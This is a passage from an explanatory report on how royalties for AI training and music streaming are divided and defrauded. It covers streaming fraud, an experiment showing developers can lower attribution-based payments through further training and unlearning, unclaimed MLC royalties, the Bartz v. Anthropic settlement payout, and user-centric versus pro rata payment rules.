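If 85% of the streams of AI tracks are fake, and AI tracks make up 1 to 3% of all streams, then fake streams of AI music are about 0.9 to 2.6% of the total. Fake streams of every kind make up 8%, so AI tracks account for between a tenth and a third of the fraud that Deezer detects. This is a rough estimate, because the percentages may not cover the same months. Still, a ban on AI music would probably leave most of the fraud in place.

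Deezer's main countermeasure is to leave detected fake streams out of its royalty calculation, which keeps the money in the pool for everyone else. It also removes AI tracks from its recommendations, more than 42 million of them between January 2025 and August 2026. In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would take down AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026).

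These numbers measure effort better than success. Deezer's 85% covers only the fake streams that its software caught, and the company sells that software to others. Outsiders can't tell how many fake streams the software missed or how many real ones it wrongly rejected. Uploads have more than quadrupled while Deezer has been refusing to pay for the fake streams it detects. One company's policy may matter little to uploaders, because a distributor typically delivers the same track to many services and a fraudster needs only some of them to pay.

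### When the company that pays does the gaming

A streaming service can't easily change which songs its customers play. An AI company that pays by measured influence has more control over its payments, because it trains the model on which the scores depend. Keating and colleagues tested whether a company could use that control to pay less while following every rule.

The conditions are deliberately hard for the company. An independent scorer receives the real training data, model and outputs. The company doesn't know which attribution method the scorer uses and can't run it. It can only choose how to train the model further before releasing it.

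They exploit a weakness in influence methods, which tend to give more credit to works that the model has learned badly. In TRAK, this comes from the factor q(m), which is one minus the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Suppose the model gives the correct next note in our ballad a probability of 0.5, so the factor is also 0.5. If the company trains the model further on the ballad and the probability rises to 0.9, the factor drops to 0.1. With everything else equal, the ballad's score falls to a fifth of what it was, although the model now predicts the song better.

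The reverse also works. Some of the training material costs the company nothing, because it is out of copyright or the company already owns it. If the company makes the model partly forget that material, its scores rise, and it pushes paid works out of the ranking. Researchers call this unlearning. Keating and colleagues combined the two steps by training the model to minimise

(average error on the authors' books) − (average error on the free books)

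They limited how strongly the second part could affect each update, because unlearning can wreck a model if it goes too far.

Their test model was NanoGPT, a small text model with about 11 million parameters that predicts one character at a time. They trained it on the 20 most downloaded books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They treated five of the books as free and the other 15 as if their authors were owed money, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. The model then continued 200 passages, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the scorer ranked all the training examples, and the payment was divided equally among the top 1,000.

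| Version of the model | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra | Next characters right, authors' books | Continuations matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Further training on the authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| The same, with weak unlearning of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| The same, with stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

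For the last column, the researchers asked another model, GPT-4o, which of the 20 books each continuation sounded like. After the strongest version of the attack, GPT-4o could more easily recognise the model's writing as the authors', but the authors' share of each dollar under TRAK fell from $0.72 to $0.26. The worst-hit author's share fell from $0.13 to $0.01.

The fourth column is the main reason for doubt. The model gets 48 characters in 100 right instead of 68, and no company would damage a commercial product that badly to save on royalties. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted, meaning it learned its training passages too closely and became worse on passages it hadn't seen. Such a model could still sound strongly of Jane Austen. So the experiment supports the claim that pay can fall while a recognisable style survives, but not the broader claim that the company gets more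 value from the authors while paying them less.

The results also depend heavily on the method. Under LoGra, the authors lost at most 12 cents, and stronger unlearning hardly changed that. Further training alone, the step a company could most easily defend as ordinary practice, cost the authors 5 to 7 cents. The big losses occurred only with unlearning, and a company would struggle to explain why it wanted its model to forget *Moby-Dick*. A licence could forbid unlearning or require the company to disclose it.

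Keating and colleagues worked only with English books and a tiny model, and say they are not arguing that every attribution-based payment system is open to this attack. They plan to test models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Larger models might lose less accuracy from further training, which would make the attack more attractive. Unlike the attacker in the experiment, a real company would also see its royalty bill every month, and could work out by trial and error which training choices lowered it.

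Changing the payout rule could fix part of the problem. In the experiment, each dollar is divided among free and paid books, and the company keeps the free books' share. If the contract instead set aside a fixed sum for outside owners and divided it only among them, the company would save nothing by shifting influence to *Moby-Dick*.

That would protect the authors as a group but not each author. In a separate demonstration, the researchers trained the model on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, then applied the attack to *Star Wars*. For a generated passage about Luke and the Death Star, George Lucas's payment under TRAK fell from $0.45 to $0.10, and the scores moved towards Shakespeare. A company could use the same technique to favour one paid owner over another, and might want to if one had a cheaper contract or owned part of the company. The scorer may have interests too,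 as Warner does now that it has agreed to buy Sureel.

A company that wanted to avoid paying could also use a cruder method, such as training a second model on the first one's output and reporting only the second model's dataset.

### Which tricks would work on training royalties

Claiming other people's works would be easier in a licensing programme for AI training than it was for MediaMuv. The musicians in that case found out because a stranger's name appeared on their videos. If somebody registered our ballad with the programme, its songwriter would see no such notice. She would learn of the claim only if she tried to register the song herself, or if the programme published a searchable list of its works and owners.

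The risk of false claims would be greatest when a scheme opens. MediaMuv had to search for songs without a registered owner, but in a new scheme covering the whole web, almost every work would start without one. A scheme that invites its members one by one, as Stim's does, is much harder to defraud but also much smaller. A broader scheme could hold back a new member's first payments for a year or so to give the real owner time to object, though honest newcomers would have to wait too.

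Fake works are a danger wherever payment depends on the number of works. In the earlier example, a $1 million fund pays for a dataset of 10 million pictures, and a photographer with 1,000 pictures gets $100. If somebody adds a million AI-generated pictures and the platform accepts them, that person collects about $91,000 and the photographer's payment falls to about $91. Generating a million pictures is cheap, and nobody has to fake an audience because the payment doesn't depend on whether anyone looks at the pictures.

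An AI company does have a reason to keep such material out, because low-quality machine output in its dataset may make its model worse, whereas hosting a fake song does almost no harm to a streaming service's business. Developers also choose what they train on, while streaming services take in tens of thousands of new tracks a day. Venable (2026) argues that the real risk from AI content on streaming services is the way abundance changes incentives, and developers have better incentives here. Some of the material would still get through. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one in a blind test, so human reviewers would need software to help them, and that software could be evaded in the same way.

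Fake streams can inflate AI royalties that are based on streaming data. A collecting society that divides AI money by streams would pay for a bot's plays twice, once from the streaming pool and again from the AI fund. Generative Content ID is similarly vulnerable because its payments depend on how much people use each generated track. An owner could generate tracks in the style of her own catalogue, have bots stream them, and collect the royalties even if the attribution scores were perfect.

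Owners can also manipulate the scores directly. Keating and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which the person supplying the data is the attacker. In one, Xinhe Wang and others, two of whom also worked on Generative Content ID, reversed the company's trick and raised the payment for chosen pieces of data by making the model's error on them as large as possible. If the model gives the right next note in a song a probability of 0.01, the factor q(m) in TRAK is 0.99, close to its maximum. A contributor might therefore earn more from a piece full of unpredictable notes than from a good song. In a third study the attacker was a developer, but the model was a simple statistical classifier and the developer had full knowledge of the scoring method, so the study is weaker evidence about generative models.

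A royalty service can't prevent this fraud by cutting pay for unusual works, because one reason to use influence scores is to pay more for music that brings something new to the model. An experimental composer and a fraudster with a random-note generator could both score highly, and the service couldn't tell them apart from the scores alone.

Retraining would show that the random notes had contributed little. If the developer left them out and trained again, the model would be about as likely as before to produce the tracks attributed to them. An auditor could limit this test to the few catalogues whose scores had risen fastest, much as a streaming service looks first at songs whose plays suddenly jump. Smith avoided that kind of attention by spreading his plays over hundreds of thousands of tracks. A contributor could likewise spread payments over many accounts, and the auditor would then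 need to know who was behind each one.

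## Unknown owners and unclaimed money

Honest owners can be as hard to identify as fraudsters. Authors die without saying who inherits their copyrights, publishers close and lose their files, and some songwriters never learn that a streaming service owes them money. A payment scheme's operator still has to decide what to do with these owners' work and the money owed to them.

### Orphan books

An orphan work is a copyrighted work whose owner cannot be identified or found. The Google Books settlement would have put such works on sale, along with every other out-of-print book whose owner had not opted out. A registry set up under the settlement would have looked for missing owners and held their money in the meantime. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011, by which time Google had scanned about 12 million books.

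The 2008 version of the Google Books settlement let the registry eventually spend unclaimed money on running costs and then share the rest among known owners. The US Department of Justice objected that known owners would profit when others stayed missing. The 2009 version therefore put an independent trustee in charge of unclaimed books. After five years the registry could spend up to a quarter of the unclaimed money on searching for owners, and after ten it could ask the court to give the rest to literacy charities.

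Chin rejected that version too, mainly because of the licence rather than the money. The lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books in future, with owners' silence counting as permission. Competitors could not have got the same rights from owners nobody could find, so Google would have had a practical monopoly on unclaimed books. Chin thought Congress should decide what to do with those books. The Senate had passed an orphan works bill in 2008, but the House never voted on it.

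The EU's Orphan Works Directive of 2012 lets libraries, museums, archives and public broadcasters put an orphan work online after a "diligent search" fails to find its owner. They record the search in an EU database, and an owner who turns up later can end the work's orphan status and ask for compensation. An AI company can't use the directive, because it covers only public-interest institutions.

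Few of those institutions have used it either, because they have to search for the owner of each work separately. A British Library study of 140 books, published in 2011, found that clearing the rights took about four hours a book. At that rate, one employee would need more than two years to check 1,000 books, and might then find that many have owners who refuse permission. In 2019 the EU added an easier route for works that are no longer on sale. A collecting society can license them to libraries and similar institutions without searching for each owner, though owners can opt out.

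### Royalties without a songwriter

In February 2021 streaming services paid the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) $424 million that they had set aside for songs whose owners they could not find. In return, the 2018 law that established the MLC limited how much owners could win by suing the services for past unlicensed use.

Some of the money the MLC holds is unmatched because the MLC can't connect a recording on a service's report to a song in its database. The rest is unclaimed because the MLC has identified the song, but some or all of its shares haven't been claimed. If our ballad's distributor misspelt the title, the whole royalty might be unmatched. If the ballad has two writers and only one has registered, the MLC can pay her half, and the other half is unclaimed. The MLC's *Unclaimed Accrued Royalties* tracks both kinds together for songs streamed in 2021.

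The MLC matched about 80% of royalties when it began paying in 2021. The MLC's *Looking Ahead* (June 2026) reports an average match rate of nearly 92% on more than $4 billion processed, and a public database of over 53 million songs. The remaining 8% would be about $320 million, although the MLC may yet match some of it. A match also doesn't guarantee payment; the ballad, for example, counts as matched even if one writer's half has no owner on record.

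The law makes the MLC hold this money for at least three years and keep looking for the owners. After that, it must eventually pay whatever is left to the owners it knows, in proportion to their "relative market shares". According to The MLC's *Market Share Distributions*, it plans to start in April 2027 with the money from January 2021, then pay out one month's money each month. At that pace, songwriters would have about six years and three months to claim each month's royalties, roughly twice the legal minimum.

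The MLC will do the calculation separately for each streaming service and each type of subscription:

extra payment = U × e / E

Here U is the money left over for the month, e is what a song earned that month, and E is what all the paid songs earned. Suppose one service's main subscription plan paid $20 million in royalties for January 2021 and had $1 million left over. Each paid song then gets an extra five cents for each dollar it earned, plus interest. Before interest, a publisher whose songs earned $4 million collects an extra $200,000, and a songwriter who earned $60 collects an extra $3.

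If the ballad's missing co-writer was owed $100, that $100 is part of the $1 million. Her partner, who received his own $100 long ago, gets $5 more, and almost all of her money goes to people who had nothing to do with the ballad.

Critics, including songwriters' groups, object that the biggest publishers will get the most unclaimed money although they are probably owed the least. A large publisher has staff to register its songs, so unclaimed royalties are more likely to belong to people who manage their own. Publishers also hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the MLC's board, so they oversee the search for missing owners and receive the money if it fails. The Justice Department saw the same conflict in Google's registry. However, the law gives songwriters half the seats on the committee that oversees unclaimed royalties, and it requires publishers to pass on at least half of each market-share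 payment to their writers.

The MLC replies that it keeps rerunning old reports against its database and pays any new matches in its regular monthly distributions. It also stresses that it will divide the leftover money song by song, in proportion to what it actually paid on each one. This prevents a publisher from negotiating a larger share, and gives a songwriter with one registered song the same percentage of past payments as Universal. But it doesn't answer the main objection, because the payments on all of a publisher's songs add up to exactly its share of the market. The continued matching is a better answer, since any money matched before the leftover money for its month is divided goes to the right person.

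The critics' case is weaker because nobody knows who owns the money. Unmatched songs could include badly labelled hits, and some unclaimed shares may belong to large publishers that disagree about a split. Congress could still have chosen a recipient with less to gain, such as a fund for songwriters in need. The MLC will distribute the rest of the original $424 million later, because it wants the process working for newer royalties first.

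### Seven million copies and half a million books

The $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic is the largest attempt so far to pay copyright owners in a case about AI. It compensates them for pirated copies, since Judge William Alsup had ruled that the training itself was fair use. Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of what training is worth, but it does test whether anyone can find and pay the owners of a huge amount of text.

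| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Copies that Anthropic downloaded | about 7 million |
| Works on the court's list | 482,460 |
| Listed works with at least one deliverable notice | 480,114 |
| Listed works that somebody claimed | 449,731 |

Some of the drop from the first row to the second comes from duplicates, because pirate libraries often hold several files of the same book. The rest comes from books that didn't qualify. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026) lists the conditions. A book needed an ISBN (the standard book number) or an ASIN (Amazon's equivalent). It also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

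These conditions select claims that are easy to prove and can exclude real owners, because an author owns copyright in a book without registering it. Timely registration allows an American owner to ask for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. If the registration was made within five years, courts also presume that the facts on the certificate are true. The book numbers helped the lawyers link a pirated file to its registration.

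The conditions also made owners much easier to find. The settlement administrator, JND, combined contact details from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, the agency that issues ISBNs, the Copyright Office, Amazon and web searches. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that notices reached at least one potential owner for 99.5% of listed works. JND estimated its costs at about $15 million, or $31 per work.

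At the British Library's rate of four hours a book, the same job would have taken about 1.9 million hours, or more than a thousand years of one person's work. JND avoided this because authors and publishers had already put their names in public records. A scheme covering everything a developer trained on could not exclude all the works that lack such records.

Owners claimed 93% of the works listed in the Anthropic settlement. Class action response rates are usually below 10% by some estimates, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing scams. The payment of about $3,000 a book made filing a claim worthwhile, and publishers could file for thousands of titles at once. A scheme that paid a few dollars to people without publishers would have neither advantage.

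Owners of 1,802 works opted out in time, and nobody claimed or withdrew roughly 31,000 others. The administrator divides the fund equally among claimed works and returns nothing to Anthropic, so each claimed work gets a little more. If owners had claimed all 482,460 works, the first payment would have been about $2,054 per work instead of the planned $2,203.56.

This resembles the MLC's market-share distribution, except that a first novel gains the same $149 as a bestseller. Equal shares still favour large catalogues. The London publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, according to its *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved*. If it received half the payment on all of them, it would gain about $1 million from other people's unclaimed books in the first round. Any money left over goes to class members in another round if that is economical, and otherwise to a court-approved charitable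 purpose.

### Dividing the payment for one book

Finding a book's owner was often easier than establishing how much of the book they owned. For trade and university press books, the default is an equal split between author and publisher, which applies if both accept it. Self-published authors, and authors whose rights had returned to them, can claim everything.

Educational books have no default split between author and publisher, because their contracts vary more. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) reports that many educational publishers are applying the ordinary royalty rate when the contract doesn't mention damages. A textbook author on a 10% royalty would get about $220 of the first payment, while a novelist would get $1,102.

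In September, JND showed claimants what everyone else had claimed for the same book, which revealed errors in the claims. Some publishers had claimed 100% by mistake and had to correct their entries. Some authors had claimed 100% because they believed their rights had reverted, while the publisher's records showed a contract still in force. Some literary agents had claimed 15%, although agents don't own the books.

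Reversion was the most confusing problem, because an author's share depends on when the rights returned. If they returned before 10 August 2022, which the settlement treats as the date of the downloads, the Authors Guild thinks the author should usually get the full payment. If they returned later, the publisher may still be entitled to half, since it held the rights when the copying happened. An author who never asked for the rights back, or who has lost the letter, may have to rely on the publisher's goodwill. The Guild is asking publishers to give up claims on books that have had no sales for more than ten years.

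Claimants had 60 days, extended from 30, to settle a disagreement themselves. JND then tries to mediate, and a court-appointed special master decides any remaining disputes, with no appeal. No one gets paid for a book until its claimants agree or the special master rules. This is a fair way to protect the money, but a publisher with thousands of undisputed titles can wait for payment on one book more easily than the book's author can.

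The Textbook and Academic Authors Association complained to the judge on 27 October that the process was confusing, buggy and tilted toward publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026). The association is not a party to the case, and its letter contains allegations, not findings. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, gives the example of one author, seven of whose books JND still listed as disputed in October, although she and her publisher had both entered the same split.

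These mistakes are easier to see here than in streaming royalties because each claimant can see who else claimed the book and for how much. YouTube uploaders and MLC members usually have no similar form to check before payment.

### Whether the money went out

The final approval order came on 20 July 2026. Two groups of lawyers appealed, but only about fees, so payments could go ahead. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed on 2 September by the law firms representing the owners, calculated the first round:

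| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected in the account by mid-November | $1,083.0 million |
| Lawyers' fees for this round | −$71.1 million |
| Expenses and awards to the named plaintiffs | −$2.7 million |
| Reserve for future costs | −$18.2 million |
| Left for 449,731 works | $991.0 million |

These deductions total about 8% of the $1.5 billion settlement. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees, but the judge cut that to about $101.6 million because she thought the larger sum would be a windfall.

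The lawyers first promised payment by 15 November. On 23 October they and Anthropic told the court to expect it in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). JND sent notices on 13 November, and claimants had until 20 November to dispute a listed payment. The settlement's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, still listed the payment as expected in late November.

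*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 28 November that payments were reaching authors that week. Bloomsbury provided better evidence of payment on 7 December, when it announced that it had received £7.2 million ($9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026).

Half of $2,203.56 for each of 14,087 titles would be about $15.5 million, and Bloomsbury received roughly 60% of that. Disputed titles are held for a later round, and rights to some books may have reverted to their authors or belong partly to other publishers. Bloomsbury says it is still working with the administrator on future payments. The judge ordered the parties to file an accounting within 21 days of the distribution being substantially complete, which will make it clearer how many of the 449,731 works are in the same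 position.

Anthropic still owes the last $450 million plus interest, due by 25 September 2027 or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event, whichever comes first. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), from a company that sells writing software, reports that the November share sale triggered the earlier deadline. After the remaining fees, the final instalment should add about $930 per work, bringing the total per work to a little over $3,100.

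### Books that didn't qualify

Many authors missed out on payment because someone else had not registered their copyrights. Publishing contracts often make registration the publisher's job. One author complained, in a reply quoted by Writer Beware, that a publisher's failure to register three books had cost the author $4,500, and that the publisher would still take half the money for the two it did register. Macmillan has offered to compensate authors whose books it failed to register, and the Authors Guild hopes other publishers will do the same. If a contract required the publisher to register the book, the author may be able to sue.

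Foreign books had a further disadvantage because foreign publishers have little everyday reason to register with the US Copyright Office. Self-published authors and several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to widen the class. Copyright treaties forbid countries from making foreign authors register before their copyright is recognised, but American law can still limit statutory damages to works registered in time.

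Registering didn't always bring a full payment either. The Copyright Office lets authors register several works under one number, and each number counts as one work on the court's list. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reports a class member's objection that this undercounts the books. An author who registered five short novels together would get about $3,100 in total, while one who registered them separately would get about $15,500.

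The judge overruled the objections and held that owners outside the class had no standing to object. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) points out that the most substantial complaints came from those owners. The judge reasoned that the settlement takes nothing from them, because it releases Anthropic only from claims over listed works and they can still sue.

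That right has limited value for an author with an unregistered novel. She couldn't get statutory damages for copying that happened before she registered the book, and if the book is American, she would have to register it before suing. She would have to prove what a pirated copy cost her, perhaps the price of one paperback. By contrast, about 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, and because their books are registered, they can seek up to $150,000 per book if the infringement was wilful.

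An owner on the list who can't be reached or doesn't respond after reasonable efforts also forfeits the claim to that work's money, according to the settlement's FAQ as quoted by a commenter on Writer Beware. Google's revised settlement would have held such money for ten years, and the MLC will hold unclaimed royalties from its first month for more than six years. In this settlement, the deadline for claims was 30 March 2026, about four months after the main mailing, though the lawyers have asked the judge to consider a small number of late requests.

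### Licence and ownership records in AI datasets

The court could build its list because books have identifying numbers, registrations and publishers. Most AI datasets have much poorer records. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models. It found that the popular websites where developers download such datasets omitted more than 70% of licences, and that more than half of the licences they gave were wrong.

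These errors concern datasets, mostly collections for further training, such as sets of questions and answers, rather than the huge web archives used first. The audit therefore doesn't show that half of all training works have the wrong owner. It may understate the problem for payment, because a dataset's licence usually comes from whoever compiled it. If a student collects 10,000 song lyrics and releases them under an open licence, a website can label that licence correctly even though the lyrics belong to music publishers who never agreed to it.

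Duplicates can also distort payments. If a developer paid per file, an author whose novel appeared three times would get three shares. In 2021, the researchers Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent examined BookCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 self-published books used to train early language models. They found thousands of repeated copies, as well as books whose copyright notices forbade redistribution. The lawyers in Bartz had to remove duplicates from seven million files before anyone could count the works, and they did it with identifiers that a typical web page lacks.

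Developers building new datasets could record a standard identifier for each book or song when they acquire the file. This would make errors easier to find and correct but wouldn't prevent them. Music has standard codes for both recordings and compositions, yet Content ID's records still credited a Haydn piece to Bartók.

A forum post or a product review may have no identifier to record. Administering each work in the Anthropic settlement cost $31, about 1% of the award for that work. The same $31 would be more than a hundred times the 27 cents that the author of 200 reviews might earn in a year from a fund that pays by the amount of text.

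## Who ends up with the money

Even a scheme that found every owner and caught every fraudster would pay a few creators well and most very little, partly because audiences play a small number of songs far more than the rest. The rule for dividing the money can widen or narrow the gap. Contracts then determine how much of a song's earnings reaches the people who made it, and a better division rule wouldn't change the contracts singers have already signed.

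### What people listen to

Researchers working for the UK's Intellectual Property Office (2021) analysed British streaming in October of each year from 2014 to 2020. From 2016 onwards, the most popular 1% of tracks received 75 to 80% of streams, and the top 10% received 95 to 97%. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, reported in November 2022 that the top 0.4% of artists accounted for more than 60% of streams.

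The newest worldwide figures look similar. The *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) from Luminate, a music data company, counts 253 million tracks, of which 120.5 million had ten streams or fewer. Tracks with 1 million to 50 million streams made up about 0.2% of the total but accounted for 49.4% of listening.

Luminate doesn't report the top 1%'s share of streams, but a minimum can be calculated from its counts. About 2.9 million tracks, or 1.1%, had at least 100,000 streams. Even if every one of them outside the band from 1 million to 50 million had only the minimum number of streams for its band, the 2.9 million together would have taken about 76% of the year's 5.1 trillion streams, so their true share must be higher. Luminate includes tracks that nobody played, so its figures can't be strictly compared with the British ones.

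Popularity depends partly on what services recommend and what labels pay to market, as well as on taste. Any scheme that divides money by streams, including an AI fund that uses streaming data, will concentrate its payments in the same way.

### Two ways to divide a subscription

Suppose a streaming service has two subscribers who pay $10 each, and ignore the service's own cut. One plays artist X 90 times, and the other plays artist Y 10 times. Pro rata payment puts the $20 in one pool and divides it by plays, so X gets $18 and Y gets $2. The alternative, user-centric payment, divides each person's fee among only the artists that person played, so X and Y get $10 each. In symbols:

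user-centric payment to artist i = Σ r(u) × s(u, i) / s(u)

For each subscriber u, r(u) is the fee, s(u) is the number of plays, and s(u, i) is the number of plays of artist i. The sum runs over all subscribers.

Under the pro rata rule, $8 of the second subscriber's $10 went to an artist she never played. User-centric payment stops that. It helps artists whose fans don't listen much, and those aren't necessarily the lesser-known artists. If Y is a star with casual listeners and X is a cult act with devoted ones, switching to user-centric payment moves $8 from X to Y.

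Studies of user-centric streaming payouts contradict one another, partly because researchers used different data and methods. France's national music centre, the CNM, therefore ran its own study, published as *Music streaming* (2021). The ten biggest artists would lose 17.2% of their royalties, and their share of all payouts would fall from 9.3% to 7.7%, according to Music In Africa's *Study reveals ‘limited impact’ with user-centric streaming payouts*. Artists ranked below 10,000th in popularity would see their royalties change by a few euros a year at most, on average. Some genres would gain much more, with classical music up 24%, blues 18% and jazz 10%, according to Jazzfuel's *What is User-Centric Streaming*.

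*Alternative payment models in the music streaming market* (Moreau, Wikström and colleagues, 2024) simulated the change with 890 million streams by 154,505 users. Superstars, rap and new releases would lose the most. The paper also tested an "artist-centric" system, which is meant to give professional artists more, and found that it did not significantly raise their pay. Deezer introduced such a system in October 2023, with higher pay for artists who have a steady following, restrictions on noise recordings and a "user-centric" cap, according to a panel description on Dailymotion.

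SoundCloud, a service popular with independent musicians, has paid some artists by the user-centric method since April 2021. *Building a fan economy with Fan-Powered Royalties* (2022), which the research firm MIDiA produced with SoundCloud, reports that 56% of 118,000 participants earned more than they would have under pro rata. A study of 50,000 SoundCloud artists by the musicians' association Pro Musik put the figure at 41.5%, but found that one artist in five could have doubled their income, according to Music Business Worldwide's *User-centric*. These results fit the French ones if switching to user-centric payment moves a lot of money between individual artists but only a little from the top of the market to the bottom.

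Economists disagree about whether pro rata or user-centric payment is better in principle. Earlier studies set out conditions a fair rule should meet and favoured user-centric payment. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) takes a similar approach but supports pro rata. Duke Fuqua's *How Should Music Streaming Services Pay Artists?* reports that user-centric payment might be unsustainable if the most popular artists appeal mainly to heavy listeners. In the model behind this finding, an artist who earns too little on the platform can leave and sell directly to fans.

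User-centric payment has a clearer advantage against bots. The bot account in the earlier example cost $10 a month and drew about $43 from the shared pool. If its plays could direct only its own fee, it would lose money. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) defends pro rata by arguing that every artist does best by staying honest as long as the technology for faking streams isn't too powerful. Michael Smith's $8 million suggests that this condition doesn't always hold.

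### Spotify's minimum

Spotify pays no recording royalties on a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year, and the money goes to tracks that reach this minimum. In *Revisiting the Pyramid of Inequality that is Streaming Music*, the musician dadadrummer concludes that 88% of tracks earn nothing. That figure is approximate because it applies Spotify's minimum to Luminate's count of plays on all services. A track with 1,500 plays across several services could have fewer than 1,000 on Spotify.

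The rule affects a large number of tracks but very little money. Even if every track in Luminate's three lowest bands had reached the top of its band, that 88% of tracks would have had about 48 billion streams, less than 1% of the total. If Spotify's listeners behave like everyone else's, the rule raises payments to other tracks by roughly 1% at most. At 0.3 cents a stream, a track just below the threshold loses about $3 a year.

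Musicians with many little-played recordings lose more. A musician with 100 tracks and 900 Spotify streams on each has 90,000 streams and earns nothing, while one track with 90,000 streams earns about $270. The minimum would not have been much of an obstacle to Smith. In the earlier example, his bots played each song 24 times a day, or about 8,800 times a year, which would be enough to exceed the minimum on several services at once.

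IMPALA's *Combating the Emergence of a Two Tier Industry* (2025) argues that the payment systems the services have tried so far were too narrow in focus. IMPALA represents independent labels, whose artists have the most to gain from some of the alternatives it recommends.

### Two dollars a work

A levy on AI companies would divide a smaller sum among even more works. Suppose a 1% levy on $10 billion of revenue raises $100 million, and a fund shares it equally among 50 million works. Each work gets $2, so a songwriter with ten songs gets $20, or $17 to $18 after a typical collecting society's deduction. Paying $200 for every work would take the companies' entire revenue. If the fund covered all 253 million tracks that Luminate counted, each would get about 40 cents.

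To avoid sending millions of tiny payments, a fund might set its own minimum payment. If the minimum were $10, anyone with fewer than five works would get nothing. Giving their money to the remaining owners would have much the same effect as distributing unclaimed song royalties by market share.

Equal shares are only one way to divide the money. Suppose three owners divide $1,000. A company owns 800 ambient tracks of ten minutes each, a pop label owns 150 songs of three minutes, and an experimental composer owns 50 pieces of five minutes. The label gets 90% of the three owners' streams, the company 9% and the composer 1%. Suppose also that somebody could measure influence perfectly and credited the company with 30% of it, the label with 50% and the composer with 20%.

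| Rule | Ambient company | Pop label | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per owner | $333 | $333 | $333 |
| Equal share per work | $800 | $150 | $50 |
| By minutes of music | $920 | $52 | $29 |
| By streams | $90 | $900 | $10 |
| By influence | $300 | $500 | $200 |

Paying each owner an equal share is best for the composer, but it rewards anyone who registers under several names. Paying per work, or by volume as Shutterstock's contributor fund does, favours whoever has the most material. Paying by influence is the only rule in the table that rewards what a work added to the model, but only if the influence scores are right, and the tests on music models suggest that they seldom would be for a single artist.

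The same choice matters a great deal to the major labels. The CMA's *Music Streaming Executive Summary* puts their combined share of UK streams at over 70%. Luminate found that the majors and their distribution companies delivered only 3.8% of the tracks uploaded worldwide in 2025. On those figures, they would get more than $70 million of a $100 million recording fund if it were divided by streams, but $3.8 million if it were divided equally among that year's new tracks. The comparison is rough because it mixes British listening with worldwide uploads, and because the majors own a larger share of older music than of new uploads.

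Paying per track would send most of the rest to independent musicians and bulk uploaders. Some in the industry link the growth in independent uploads to AI-generated music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026). Excluding unregistered tracks from a fund would shift money back towards the majors, which register far more of their catalogue in Content ID than independent labels do.

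User-centric payment would be hard to combine with a levy on training, because nothing connects a particular customer to particular works. A service with attribution scores could pay this way by dividing each subscriber's fee among the works that influenced that subscriber's tracks. One person who generated thousands of tracks could then no longer draw on everyone else's fees.

Even accurate influence scores might not raise a creator's total pay. In the contract that Zhang and colleagues propose, the fixed fee only tops up the royalty to what the musician could earn without the deal, and that amount shrinks as AI music improves. The earlier musician would license her catalogue for $1,000 a month, and her royalty averages $100. If competition from AI cuts what she could earn elsewhere to $600, the platform can lower her fixed fee from about $900 to about $500, even though her royalty stays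 the same and her contribution to the model may not have changed.

### Paid for data, without customers

Payment can also change what customers buy, as the earlier example from Luo and colleagues showed. They model a platform that sells pictures by two creators and an AI. Customers' tastes lie along a line with one creator at each end, and a creator's picture is worth less to customers further from that creator. The AI can match any customer's taste exactly if it has trained on both creators' work.

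The paper illustrates the model with two creators whose quality scores are 0.7 and 0.4. If one point is worth $100, the stronger creator's picture is worth $70 to a customer who shares her taste completely, and the weaker creator's is worth $40. An AI picture is worth $55 to every customer, and the platform charges that price. Creators keep 30% of the revenue from their own pictures. Staying on the platform also has a cost for them, which is about $516 for the weaker creator if there are 1,000 customers.

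When the platform pays nothing for training, the weaker creator has to cover that $516 from sales. If human pictures are priced at $35.10, she sells 49 and breaks even. If the price rose by a dollar, she would sell only 39, lose money and leave, taking her training data with her. The platform would then earn less than it did before it had an AI, so it keeps the price of human work low.

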